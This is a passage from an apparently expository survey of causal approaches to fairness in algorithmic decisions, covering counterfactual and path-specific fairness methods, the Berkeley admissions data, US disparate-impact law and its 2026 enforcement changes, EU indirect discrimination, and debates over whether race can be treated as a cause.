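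On the real law-school data, the method's error was 0.902 and the knowledge model's was 0.904, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On US census records, the method correctly predicted whether people earned over $50,000 in 74.8% of cases, compared with 72.7% for the knowledge model and 72.4% for always giving the same answer. The extra variable is a strong assumption, because if race itself affects the outcome, a variable inferred partly from race can carry that effect into the predictions.

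*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual fairness to ranges instead of single predictions. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of past cases to choose how wide a range must be to contain the true outcome with a given probability, such as 90%. To make the range fair, the method measures how far each possible outcome is from two predictions, one made with the person's actual attribute and one with the alternative. It averages the two distances and keeps every outcome whose average is below a cut-off. Swapping the actual and counterfactual versions of the person leaves the average unchanged, so both get the same range.

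The method relies on the same two assumptions as Zhou and colleagues' method. The table shows its results for a 90% target on the law-school data, with race as the protected attribute. The last column gives the share of the combined actual and counterfactual ranges that only one of them covers.

| Method | True grade in range | Average width | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 89.8% | 2.85 | 41% |
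| Combining the actual and counterfactual ranges | 94.4% | 3.57 | 0% |
| Zhou and colleagues' fair predictor, then conformal prediction | 89.7% | 2.96 | 0% |
| Averaging the distances | 90.0% | 3.11 | 0% |

Averaging the distances leaves the original predictor unchanged, so it stays more accurate than the fair predictors but also stays unfair. A school that ranked applicants by the original predictor's single predictions would gain nothing from the fair ranges. The ranges are also too wide to be of much use. For comparison, a 90% range that ignored every feature would be about 3.1 wide if grades follow a bell curve with the spread implied by Tian and colleagues' figure for identical predictions. When the researchers added noise to the counterfactuals, the averaging method's mismatch rose to about 3%, still far below that of ordinary conformal prediction.

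Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, do without a causal model. They run an existing classifier twice, once with each value of the protected attribute and with all other features unchanged, and average the two results:

f̂(x) = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

This resembles the formula of Zhou and colleagues but uses the person's actual features x in both terms, so the methods require quite different knowledge.

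| Method | What the analyst must know or assume |
|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Counterfactual features; U independent of A and recoverable from X and A |
| Ma and colleagues | Which features A affects, and enough assumptions to learn their counterfactual distribution |
| Tian and colleagues | A causal graph with an unrecorded cause of both A and Y |
| Guldogan and colleagues | The same as Zhou and colleagues, plus past cases comparable to new ones |
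| Arévalo and Oliva | No causal model, but a classifier that takes A as an input |

### Why flipping the recorded attribute is not enough

Changing the recorded value of A while keeping X fixed tests only the direct effect of the attribute on the prediction and misses any effect that passes through other features. The rule used by the college described earlier, which admits everyone with a test score of at least 70, passes this test for every applicant, yet it rejects some people with A = 1 who would have been admitted if A had been 0. An organisation that objects only to the direct effect might accept this rule, but it isn't counterfactually fair.

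The flip test can also flag a fair rule as biased. The college's counterfactually fair prediction is 59.2 + 0.5(T − 70 + 8A). For an applicant with A = 1 and a test score of 68, flipping the record to A = 0 lowers the predicted mark from 62.2 to 58.2. The test counts this drop as bias, but the flip keeps the test score at 68, which is impossible because the attribute affects the score.

Averaging the predictions for both values of A makes this fair prediction unfair. The applicant's averaged prediction is (62.2 + 58.2)/2 = 60.2. With A = 0, they would have scored 76 on the test, and their averaged prediction would have been 64.2. The average no longer depends directly on A, so it can't correct for A's effect on the test score.

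Arévalo and Oliva state that they use "counterfactual" in a purely operational sense, and that their guarantee of demographic parity requires X to be independent of A. X depends on A in all three of their data sets, and gaps remain. The table shows the gap between groups' positive prediction rates, in percentage points, before and after averaging.

| Data and protected attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
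|---|---|---|---|
| US census income, sex | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German Credit, age | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

Accuracy never fell by as much as 0.7 percentage points, and it rose slightly in two cases. The method often reduces gaps, but the paper wrongly guarantees that the remaining gap in equalized odds is at most half of the classifier's average response to flipping A. A classifier that ignores A doesn't respond to flipping it, so the bound would be zero even if the classifier relied on features that closely track race or sex.

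## Which causal paths are acceptable, in models and in law

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the protected attribute on a decision as unfair, whichever causal path it follows. Yet hardly anyone would object to a hospital hiring only licensed nurses, even though it will hire fewer people from a group that holds fewer licences. Path-specific fairness can allow for such cases because it accepts effects along some causal paths but not others. Discrimination law makes a similar distinction when it lets an employer defend a requirement that is necessary for the job.

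### Splitting a gap into three parts

The standard graph has three links between the protected attribute A and the decision D: the direct arrow, the path through the mediators W, and the association through the confounders Z. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) shows how to divide a gap between groups among these three links.

Let D_{A←1} be the decision a person would get if their attribute were 1, with the effects on their mediators carried through. Let D_{A←1, W₀} be the decision if their attribute were 1 but their mediators stayed as they would be with an attribute of 0. The parts are then:

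- Direct: P(D_{A←1, W₀} = 1 | A = 0) − P(D = 1 | A = 0)
- Indirect: P(D_{A←1} = 1 | A = 0) − P(D_{A←1, W₀} = 1 | A = 0)
- Spurious: P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D_{A←1} = 1 | A = 0)

When the parts are added, the middle terms cancel, leaving the whole gap, P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0). Plecko and Bareinboim use the same quantities but reverse the signs of the last two and subtract them. "Spurious" means only that A doesn't cause this part of the gap, although the difference in decisions is real.

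Suppose caseworkers give out training places with the following probability, where A is 1 for citizens, W is 1 for people with a school certificate and Z is 1 for people over 40:

P(D = 1 | A, Z, W) = 0.20 + 0.10A + 0.30W + 0.20Z

Among citizens, 70% hold a certificate, compared with 40% of foreigners, and nationality causes that difference. Citizens are also more likely to be over 40 years old (60%, compared with 40% of foreigners), but nationality doesn't cause the age difference. Age has no effect on whether someone holds a certificate.

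| Case | Share with a place | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners as they are | 40% | |
| Caseworkers treat them as citizens, but their certificates stay the same | 50% | Direct: 10 points |
| They also have the certificates they would have had as citizens | 59% | Indirect: 9 points |
| Actual citizens, more of whom are over 40 | 63% | Spurious: 4 points |

The three parts add up to the gap of 23 points. To estimate the direct part from records, an auditor fits a model f(a, z, w) of the chance of a place, uses it to predict each foreigner's chance under both nationalities, and averages the differences:

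Direct = Σ [f(1, z, w) − f(0, z, w)] × P(z, w | A = 0)

The indirect part keeps a = 1 and changes how common each value of the mediators is:

Indirect = Σ f(1, z, w) × [P(w | A = 1, z) − P(w | A = 0, z)] × P(z | A = 0)

The remainder is the spurious part. These formulas are correct only if the standard graph is correct, including its assumption that no hidden variable influences both the mediators and the decision.

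The split between direct and indirect parts can also depend on which the auditor changes first. Suppose a certificate adds 30 points to a citizen's chance of a place and nothing to a foreigner's, because caseworkers don't recognise foreign schools. If the auditor first changes how caseworkers treat foreigners, the direct part is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points and the indirect part is 0.3 × 30 = 9. If the auditor first gives foreigners more certificates, caseworkers ignore them, so the indirect part is zero and the direct part is 21. Someone who accepts differences due to schooling would excuse 9 points of the gap under the first order and none under the second.

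### Carrying a counterfactual along one path

Path-specific fairness requires that the decision stay the same if the attribute is changed along the forbidden paths. To check this for one person, an auditor uses the three-step method described earlier, but gives the attribute different values in different equations.

The applicant from the test-score example has A = 1 and T = 70 − 8A + U = 68, so U = 6. Suppose assessors turn the score into a rating, R = T − 5A, which marks down the group with A = 1 by 5 points, and the college admits applicants rated at least 70.

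| Where the attribute changes to 0 | Test score | Rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68 | 63 | Refuse |
| Only in the rating equation (direct path) | 68 | 68 | Refuse |
| Only in the test-score equation (path through the test) | 76 | 71 | Admit |
| In both | 76 | 76 | Admit |

If only the direct path is forbidden, refusing this applicant is fair, because the rating without the markdown would have been 68, which is still too low. If the path through the test is also forbidden, the refusal is unfair. The rule as a whole is unfair in both cases, because it also refuses an applicant with A = 1, a test score of 72 and a rating of 67, who would have got in without the markdown.

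A designer can repair the rule by correcting only the effects that run along forbidden paths. Dropping the markdown removes the direct effect. Adding 8 points to the test scores of applicants with A = 1 would also remove the effect through the test. Blocking each path can reduce accuracy.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, limit the average effect along forbidden paths. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, asks whether each individual would get the same decision if their protected attribute were different along those paths. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, connect both to a thought experiment by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which female applicants keep their choice of department but write "male" on the form.

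### The Berkeley admissions data

Pearl's example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, its graduate school admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) compared the sexes within each department and found no pattern of discrimination against women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants.

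The statistical software R includes the counts for the six largest departments, where the overall gap was larger.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

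If no path from sex to admission is acceptable, the full gap of 14 percentage points between men's and women's admission rates counts against the university. Accepting the path through department choice leaves only the direct effect, which is almost zero. If each department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, 555 women would have got in, and 557 actually did, so the effect through department choice accounts for the whole gap.

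That near-zero average combines differences that run in opposite directions. Department A admitted 22 more women than it would have at its rate for men, while departments C and E together admitted 32 fewer. Bhadane and colleagues warn that such effects can cancel, so they prefer to require equal treatment in every department. Department A fails that standard because its admission rate was 20 percentage points higher for women than for men, a gap of about five standard errors. The average also depends on whether the auditor weights departments by women's applications or men's. Men applied to department A far more often than women did, so if departments had admitted men at their rates for women, 51.6% of men would have got in instead of 44.5%.

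Whether department choice should be an acceptable path is a separate question. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest that society may have steered women away from certain departments without the university itself discriminating. But the indirect part of the gap also depends on how many places each department offers, which a university partly controls. Expanding the departments that women prefer would narrow the gap even if no woman changed her application.

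### What the 2025 tests could and could not detect

Comparing men and women within a department can mislead if an unrecorded factor affects both which department people apply to and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the original study in the 1970s, using state of residence as an example. Bhadane and colleagues also suggest technical skill.

Suppose half of the men who apply to an engineering department are strong candidates, and all of the women are. The department admits 60% of strong men, 20% of weak men and 40% of strong women. Overall, it admits 40% of each sex, although a strong woman has a much lower chance of admission than an equally strong man. The equal overall rates hide this discrimination, and a fair department would have admitted women at a higher rate than men.

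Bhadane and colleagues therefore tested the data while allowing for a hidden common cause of department choice and admission. If sex has no direct effect, then for every department w:

max P(W = w, D = 1 | A = a) + max P(W = w, D = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1

Each maximum is over the two sexes. Without a direct effect, a person who applied to department w would get the same decision as a man or as a woman. The chance that a random person would get into that department is therefore at least the first term, and the chance of refusal is at least the second. The two chances can't add up to more than 1.

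In the six-department data, the largest total is 0.32, for department C. The researchers drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the counts, and none violated the inequality. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data, because models with and without a direct effect fit them equally well. Three definitions of having no direct effect, based on the graph, on interventions and on individual counterfactuals, all lead to this test.

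The test had almost no chance of finding discrimination in these data. A department's total can't exceed the share of men who applied to it plus the share of women who did, and that sum is at most 0.44. The data would have passed even if every department had admitted all the men and none of the women. The inequality can fail only when one department receives a large share of all applicants.

The same analysis also limits how large the direct effect could be in each department. If everyone had applied to department A, being female could have changed the chance of admission by between −84 and +80 percentage points. Narrowing that range would require records of applicants' qualifications, or an experiment that sends departments applications that are identical except for the name. An organisation that wants to defend a gap as the result of applicants' choices needs this kind of evidence.

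### The American disparate-impact test

US employment law faced a similar question in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Black workers challenged a North Carolina power company's use of a high-school diploma requirement and aptitude tests to decide who could work outside its lowest-paid department. In 1960, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, prohibits such requirements unless they relate to the job, even if the employer meant no harm.

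Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. It has three stages:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, one group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
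3. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that has less impact and serves the employer's needs, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 40 kg, which 80% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants can do. The women's pass rate is 0.38 times the men's, so the test has a disparate impact. The warehouse defends the test by saying that its staff lift boxes all day. But if no box weighs more than 20 kg, a 20-kg test would be enough. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass that test, the ratio rises to 0.84, and the warehouse would probably lose a legal challenge to the 40-kg test.

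Other laws have similar tests. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims, but required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy causes the disparity. Plecko and Bareinboim cite that requirement as a reason to analyse discrimination causally.

### Business necessity as a set of permitted paths

Plecko and Bareinboim read disparate treatment law as prohibiting only the direct path. In their reading, disparate impact law in its most extreme form would prohibit every path, and each valid claim of business necessity permits one of them.

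In the training example, an auditor can use this to calculate how much of the gap is open to challenge. If no path is necessary, all 23 points are. If the course really requires a certificate, the 9 indirect points are excused and 14 remain. If the organisation can also justify favouring people over 40, only the 10 direct points remain, which have no such defence.

The calculation captures one useful feature of the law, that equal gaps can deserve different verdicts, but leaves out several others. A list of permitted paths doesn't limit how heavily a rule may rely on each one. Both of the warehouse's tests work through strength, so permitting that path would permit either test, while the third stage of the legal test is meant to choose between them. Finding a less discriminatory alternative requires comparing whole rules, including ones that nobody has used yet.

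The relevant cause is also different in law. A worker must show that the employer's practice causes the gap, so the natural comparison is between the same applicants with and without the practice. A path analysis instead estimates how outcomes would change if the applicants' sex or race were different. The two comparisons can give different results. If an employer requires applicants to pass a lifting test, which women are less likely to pass, and then a typing test, on which women do better, sex affects hiring through both tests. Dropping the lifting test could change the gap by more or less than the effect of sex through strength, because different people would then compete for the jobs.

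Disparate treatment generally requires intent to treat people differently, which a causal graph has no node for. An employer who picks a neutral-looking requirement because it will exclude one group has treated that group differently, even though the graph has no direct arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. Conversely, adding 8 points to some applicants' test scores removes an effect of the attribute, but a court could see the adjustment itself as disparate treatment.

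### When the cut-off adds to the gap

People who agree that a path is necessary may still disagree about whether a cut-off may enlarge the gap along it. Plecko and Bareinboim define two standards, both of which require the attribute to affect the score along the permitted path exactly as much as it affects the real outcome. Weak business necessity also requires that the margin complement, which is the decision minus the score, add nothing along that path, while strong business necessity allows it to add any amount.

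Suppose that 70% of male applicants to a company have a PhD, compared with 50% of female applicants, and that being male causes the difference. In the past, managers hired 10% of women without a PhD and 60% of women with one. Both rates were 5 percentage points higher for men. The company now scores each applicant by the past hiring rate for people of the same sex and PhD status, and hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, which means everyone with a PhD.

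| Part of the gap between men and women | In past hiring | Added by the cut-off | In new decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 points | −5 points | 0 |
| Indirect, through the PhD | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Total | 15 points | 5 points | 20 points |

If the PhD is a business necessity in the strong sense, the company may keep the whole gap of 20 points. If it is a necessity only in the weak sense, the company must remove the 10 points that the cut-off added. It could do this by choosing applicants at random, each with a probability equal to their score, but that would bring back the direct gap of 5 points unless the company also removed the effect of sex from the scores.

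Because the direct path isn't a necessity, the definition requires both the score and the margin complement to be free of any direct effect. The company therefore fails, which is odd because sex has no direct effect on whom it now hires. Plecko and Bareinboim use equations of the same form and report that the cut-off always enlarges the direct part, but this example shows that they are wrong when the qualification is yes-or-no.

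Another problem is that the company's scores match past hiring decisions, not how well people did the job. If managers overvalued PhDs, a score that copied their decisions would still meet the standard. The standard makes more sense when the outcome is something like loan repayment, though even those records may be biased.

The paper applies the idea to COMPAS, the reoffending score described earlier, with an imaginary court ruling that permits the indirect and spurious paths but not the direct one. The direct effect of race on the score therefore counts as a violation. The effect through mediators was smaller for the score than for actual reoffending, and the imaginary auditors accepted this, although the definition requires the two to be equal. They couldn't say whether the disparity the cut-off added along the permitted paths was lawful, because the court hadn't chosen between the weak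 and strong standards. Plecko and Bareinboim want regulators to make that choice.

### US enforcement at the end of 2026

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact claims since President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority.

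Credit was one of the first areas to change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. According to PRIA (2026), a service that tracks federal rules, the rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow claims based on a lender's effects on different groups (the "effects test"). As the Bureau reads the Act, a lending model that doesn't use race but rejects far more Black applicants would therefore not break the law unless the lender intended to discriminate.

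The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, followed on 7 August in a 2–0 decision. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, a law firm's briefing on the decision, also reports similar steps by the housing and justice departments. The FTC relaxed some obligations in earlier settlements with car dealers, but it will still bring claims of intentional discrimination under the credit law.

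The FTC gives its reasons in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. The agency argues that nearly every practice affects groups differently, and that businesses can protect themselves only by balancing their decisions by race, which it considers unconstitutional. It cites a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 that the federal government may not push employers into decisions motivated by race. The agency also says that the necessity defence often gives businesses little protection in practice.

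The agency's argument has some merit, because a manager who fears a lawsuit over any gap may well adjust decisions by race until the gap disappears. The agency also adopts Justice Clarence Thomas's objection that a disparity at an institution may reflect differences that exist outside it. But whether it does is often an empirical question, and one way to answer it is to split the gap into inherited and added parts. In the earlier hiring example, differences outside the company accounted for 2 points of a 100-point gap, and the company's cut-off created the other 98.

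The FTC has a stronger argument when it criticises how investigators guess race from surnames and addresses when a business doesn't record it. Errors in those guesses would also distort any attempt to split a disparity into causal paths, since every formula above uses A.

Employment law has changed less so far. In October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers should screen applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. A criminal record is a typical contested mediator, because arrest rates differ by race and employers consider the record relevant to the job. The commission also plans to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC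 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

None of these steps repeals Title VII. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that Congress wrote disparate impact into that law, and neither an agency nor the president can remove it. Workers can still sue employers for disparate impact, and the FTC's statement says it doesn't override state or local law. An employer that uses a learned model to hire people therefore faces less risk from federal investigators, but a court would apply much the same legal test if an applicant sued.

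### The case before the Supreme Court

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a dispute about selective public schools in Maryland. The question is whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as discriminatory must show that their group did worse than its share of the applicant pool. The parents who brought the case rely on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids intentional discrimination by public bodies, not on Title VII or any other disparate-impact statute.

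The Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) contains the parents' account of the facts. The county used to select pupils by grades, test scores and teachers' recommendations. After a consultant's report on racial disparities, it began to compare pupils with those at similar schools. Asian American pupils' share of invitations to one science programme fell from 45.6% to 31.5%. The county later switched to a lottery for pupils who scored in the top 15% of those at schools with similar levels of poverty. To enter the lottery for the science programmes, pupils at the wealthiest schools had to reach the 93rd percentile of the whole district, and pupils at the poorest had to reach the 60th. Asian American pupils disproportionately attend the wealthier schools.

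Race is not an input to the lottery, so any effect on Asian American pupils comes through the schools they attend. An auditor who considered that causal path acceptable would find nothing wrong. The parents say the county's motive for choosing this path was its effect on these pupils.

The federal appeals court for the region rejected the claim without deciding on motive, because Asian American pupils' share of places was not below their share of applicants. Suppose a group makes up 40% of applicants, and a new policy cuts its share of places from 55% to 42%. Under the court's rule, the group has suffered no disparate impact, even though it has lost 13 of every 100 places. The court's comparison resembles demographic parity, while comparing the group's share under the old and new policies measures the effect of the change.

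Somin (2026), whose wife represented the parents in a similar earlier case, argues in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that the appeals court's approach would permit deliberate discrimination against any group that does well enough. A defender of that approach could reply that the groups' shares under the old policy have no special status, and that measuring every change against them would turn them into a quota. That is a reasonable objection to using the old policy as the test of fairness, but it doesn't explain why evidence of a racial motive should become irrelevant whenever a group's share of admitted students stays above its share of applicants.

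The Association for Education Fairness says two federal appeals courts require the applicant-pool comparison and two don't. The parents' main brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the county's on 19 January 2027. According to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, the ruling could also affect how disparate impact works in employment cases.

### The European test

Indirect discrimination is the European Union's legal equivalent of disparate impact. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Other directives apply similar wording to sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, though some of those directives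 cover only employment.

The word "would" means that a claimant doesn't always need statistics on people the practice has already harmed. In European law, the employer has to address milder alternatives as part of its justification, whereas in the United States the worker has to argue for one at a separate stage. In the warehouse example, a European employer would have to explain why a 20-kg test wouldn't do. The race directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, so a foreign job-seeker who loses a training place would need to show a disadvantage tied to ethnic origin or rely on other rules, such as those on free movement for EU citizens.

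## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

Counterfactual and path-specific fairness both depend on what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that this question has an answer. If they are right, an auditor could calculate a precise figure for "the effect of race on hiring" that doesn't measure anything.

Suppose a company uses software to score CVs and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. A Black applicant scores 62. The software took off 6 points for her school, 4 for her neighbourhood and 3 for her first name, which few white people have. Would the company have interviewed her if she had been white?

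### No causation without manipulation

The best-known objection comes from Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. It has four steps:

1. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between that person's outcomes with it and without it.
2. The difference exists only if the same person could have had either treatment.
3. A person's race or sex could not have been different, because changing it would produce a different person.
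4. Race and sex therefore have no effects on anyone.

Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin turned this into a motto, "no causation without manipulation". The manipulation only has to be possible in principle, so an unethical or unaffordable experiment still counts. "She did well on the exam because her teacher coached her" is a causal claim, since the teacher might not have coached her. Holland reads "She did well because she is a woman" as meaning only that women do better than men on the exam. He accepts that schooling can be a cause, so on his view the applicant's school could have lowered her score but her race could not have.

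The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is plausible if ancestry determines race, since someone with different ancestors would arguably be someone else. Step 3 is much less plausible if race depends on how others classify a person, because another recruiter, or people in another country, might classify the same person differently.

Silva is impatient with the objection and quotes a textbook's remark that many statisticians who deny that race is a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in saying that race doesn't affect anyone's SAT score. Holland did work there, but the remark is about motives and does not weaken step 3.

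### Features that make up a category

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to the arrows that lead out of the protected attribute. Causal graphs rely on modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Without modularity, an auditor couldn't change an applicant's sex while holding her choice of department fixed, as the Berkeley analysis requires.

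They argue that modularity fails when a feature is part of what a category is. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it, and removing one hydrogen atom leaves something with different properties. In their social example, one Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic. But if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something different, and nobody could assume that being Catholic would still have the same effects.

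On this view, people's association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social status. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar point about race. They doubt that we can learn much about discrimination today by asking what effect race would have if Black and white people had the same incomes and neighbourhoods.

They also give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The rejection is irrational and perhaps cruel, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that rejecting women is, because earlobes have no wider social meaning. They would acquire one if society steered people with attached earlobes into some subjects and away from others. The direct effect of sex is therefore discriminatory because of the patterns that a causal graph labels as indirect effects.

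This explains well why discrimination is a distinctive wrong, but it is a weaker objection to measurement. An auditor can find out how the software responds to a name and leave it to moral argument to explain why that matters. The objection is also strongest for changes to a whole society. Sending one applicant to a different school wouldn't change what it means to be Black, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are possible. They reply that individual cases matter only for what they reveal about general patterns, but a case might also matter in itself to an applicant who wants to know why a company rejected her.

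They propose instead to diagram what makes up each category before debating which ways of acting on it are wrong. They don't say how to decide which features belong in the diagram.

### Which race, and which imagined person?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what a designer who changes the race variable believes race to be. They consider three views:

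- **Sceptics** think that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change.
- **Constructivists** think that race is a social position, shaped by history and power. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary it separately from those conditions.
- **Biological essentialists** think that race is an inherited physical trait. A designer could change such a trait in a model, but the view is scientifically outdated.

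They conclude that counterfactual fairness may commit its users to the biological view of race. They seem to rule out constructivism too quickly. If race is partly a matter of how others treat a person, it makes sense to ask what would have happened had they treated her differently.

Any claim about what would have happened compares the actual world with imagined ones that resemble it, and people can disagree about which resemblances matter. A white applicant with a different name but the same school and neighbourhood would score 65. A white applicant with a different name and a school and neighbourhood that the software didn't penalise would score 75, and the company would interview only the second.

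Counterfactual fairness is defined by changing a person's race along with the features that race affects. Kasirzadeh and Smart misread it as changing race and keeping everything else about the person the same, a comparison that Silva calls nonsensical at the individual level. But they also ask how a designer knows which features depend on race, and that problem remains under the correct definition because the applicant's result depends on the answer.

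They do not reject counterfactuals altogether. They list ten kinds of assumption that designers should state, including whom the designers consulted about what race is and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

### Changing what the employer sees

One reply is to study perceived race. In 2001 and 2002, researchers sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They chose first names that were much more common among either Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records, and dropped names that people surveyed in Chicago didn't associate with the expected race. Most employers received four CVs, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly gave one CV in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name.

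Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names (about one in 10) and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names (about one in 15). The gap was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight more years of experience. Most employers called nobody back, but about 8.4% favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones.

This design meets Holland's requirement, because researchers can change the name on a CV without changing a person. It also makes clear that the rest of the CV should stay the same, because a recruiter's impression of an applicant's race can't alter which school she went to years earlier. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes changing perceived race as a way around some of the difficulties. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* also defends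 experiments as tests for at least some kinds of discrimination, but accepts that causal talk about race is problematic in other cases.

Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply, arguing that people don't agree on what race is and so can't agree on what it is to perceive it. But nobody needs a theory of race to establish that changing the names changed the callbacks, only to describe that result as the effect of race. Names may also suggest social class, and many Black Americans don't have distinctive names. The experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers, and covered only jobs advertised in newspapers.

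Software is easier to test than recruiters. The company can submit the applicant's CV twice, under different names, and see both scores. Holland makes a similar point about a light switch. A person who flicks it on and off can be fairly confident of knowing both outcomes if the light behaves consistently. The same holds for the software if it always gives the same CV the same score.

The applicant would score 65 with a white-sounding name and still not get an interview. The test shows that the software penalises her name, which could keep someone with a score of 68 from getting an interview. She can't learn from the test whether she lost this interview because she is Black, since it leaves out any effect of race on her schooling or her choice of where to live.

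### Treating race as a bundle

A broader reply divides race into parts that someone could change separately. Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be feasible even if all of them together are not. They count changing a name as an intervention on one part, the perception of race. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) uses the image in its title to introduce research designs for characteristics that seem unchangeable.

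Silva attacks the argument that, because race has many parts and no single intervention obviously controls them all, no part of race can be a cause. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a name or a school can affect a decision even if "race as a whole" is too vague to change.

For the applicant, the bundle gives several answers instead of one:

| What changes | Score | Interview |
|---|---|---|
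| Nothing | 62 | No |
| Name | 65 | No |
| Name and neighbourhood | 69 | No |
| Name and school | 71 | Yes |
| Name, neighbourhood and school | 75 | Yes |

Each row describes a change that Holland could accept, since the applicant could have had another name, address or school. But somebody still has to decide which of these features are part of race. Suppose the company accepts that race may affect interviews indirectly, but not directly. If race consists only of the signal that her name sends, the refusal is fair, because she would have scored 65 without the name penalty and still been refused. If race also includes her schooling, the direct effect is 9 points and the refusal is unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is therefore also a practical problem, because nobody can tell from the data which features are part of race and which are its effects.

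The table also assumes that the penalties can be added together. If the software penalised unusual names only on CVs from little-known schools, adding the results of separate experiments on names and schools would give the wrong total.

Current work often does not discuss these choices. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, a commentary on educational testing, represents group membership as a treatment in a causal graph. As an example, Suk asks how someone from a well-off background would have performed had they come from a poorer one. That change is fairly easy to describe. Suk lists race and gender as protected variables of the same kind, but does not discuss whether they raise a different problem.

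### Reading the model as a description

Anyone who finds these counterfactuals too speculative can follow Holland and treat claims about race as claims about differences between groups. An auditor can still calculate the direct and indirect parts of a gap, because the formulas given earlier contain only averages and proportions. The "direct effect" is then the difference between groups that remains after adjusting for the recorded features.

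In the hiring example, suppose two-thirds of Black applicants have names that the software penalises by 3 points, and no white applicants do. Among applicants who are otherwise alike on paper, Black applicants would score 2 points lower on average. The company can report that difference without claiming anything about what would happen if a person's race were changed. But a name lowers any one applicant's score by either 3 points or nothing, so an applicant can't tell from the average what would have happened to her.

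Describing a gap also doesn't determine what to adjust for. The gap will be larger among all applicants than among applicants from the same schools. The auditor can't choose between these figures without a view about how the differences arose, or a moral judgement about which differences the company may act on.

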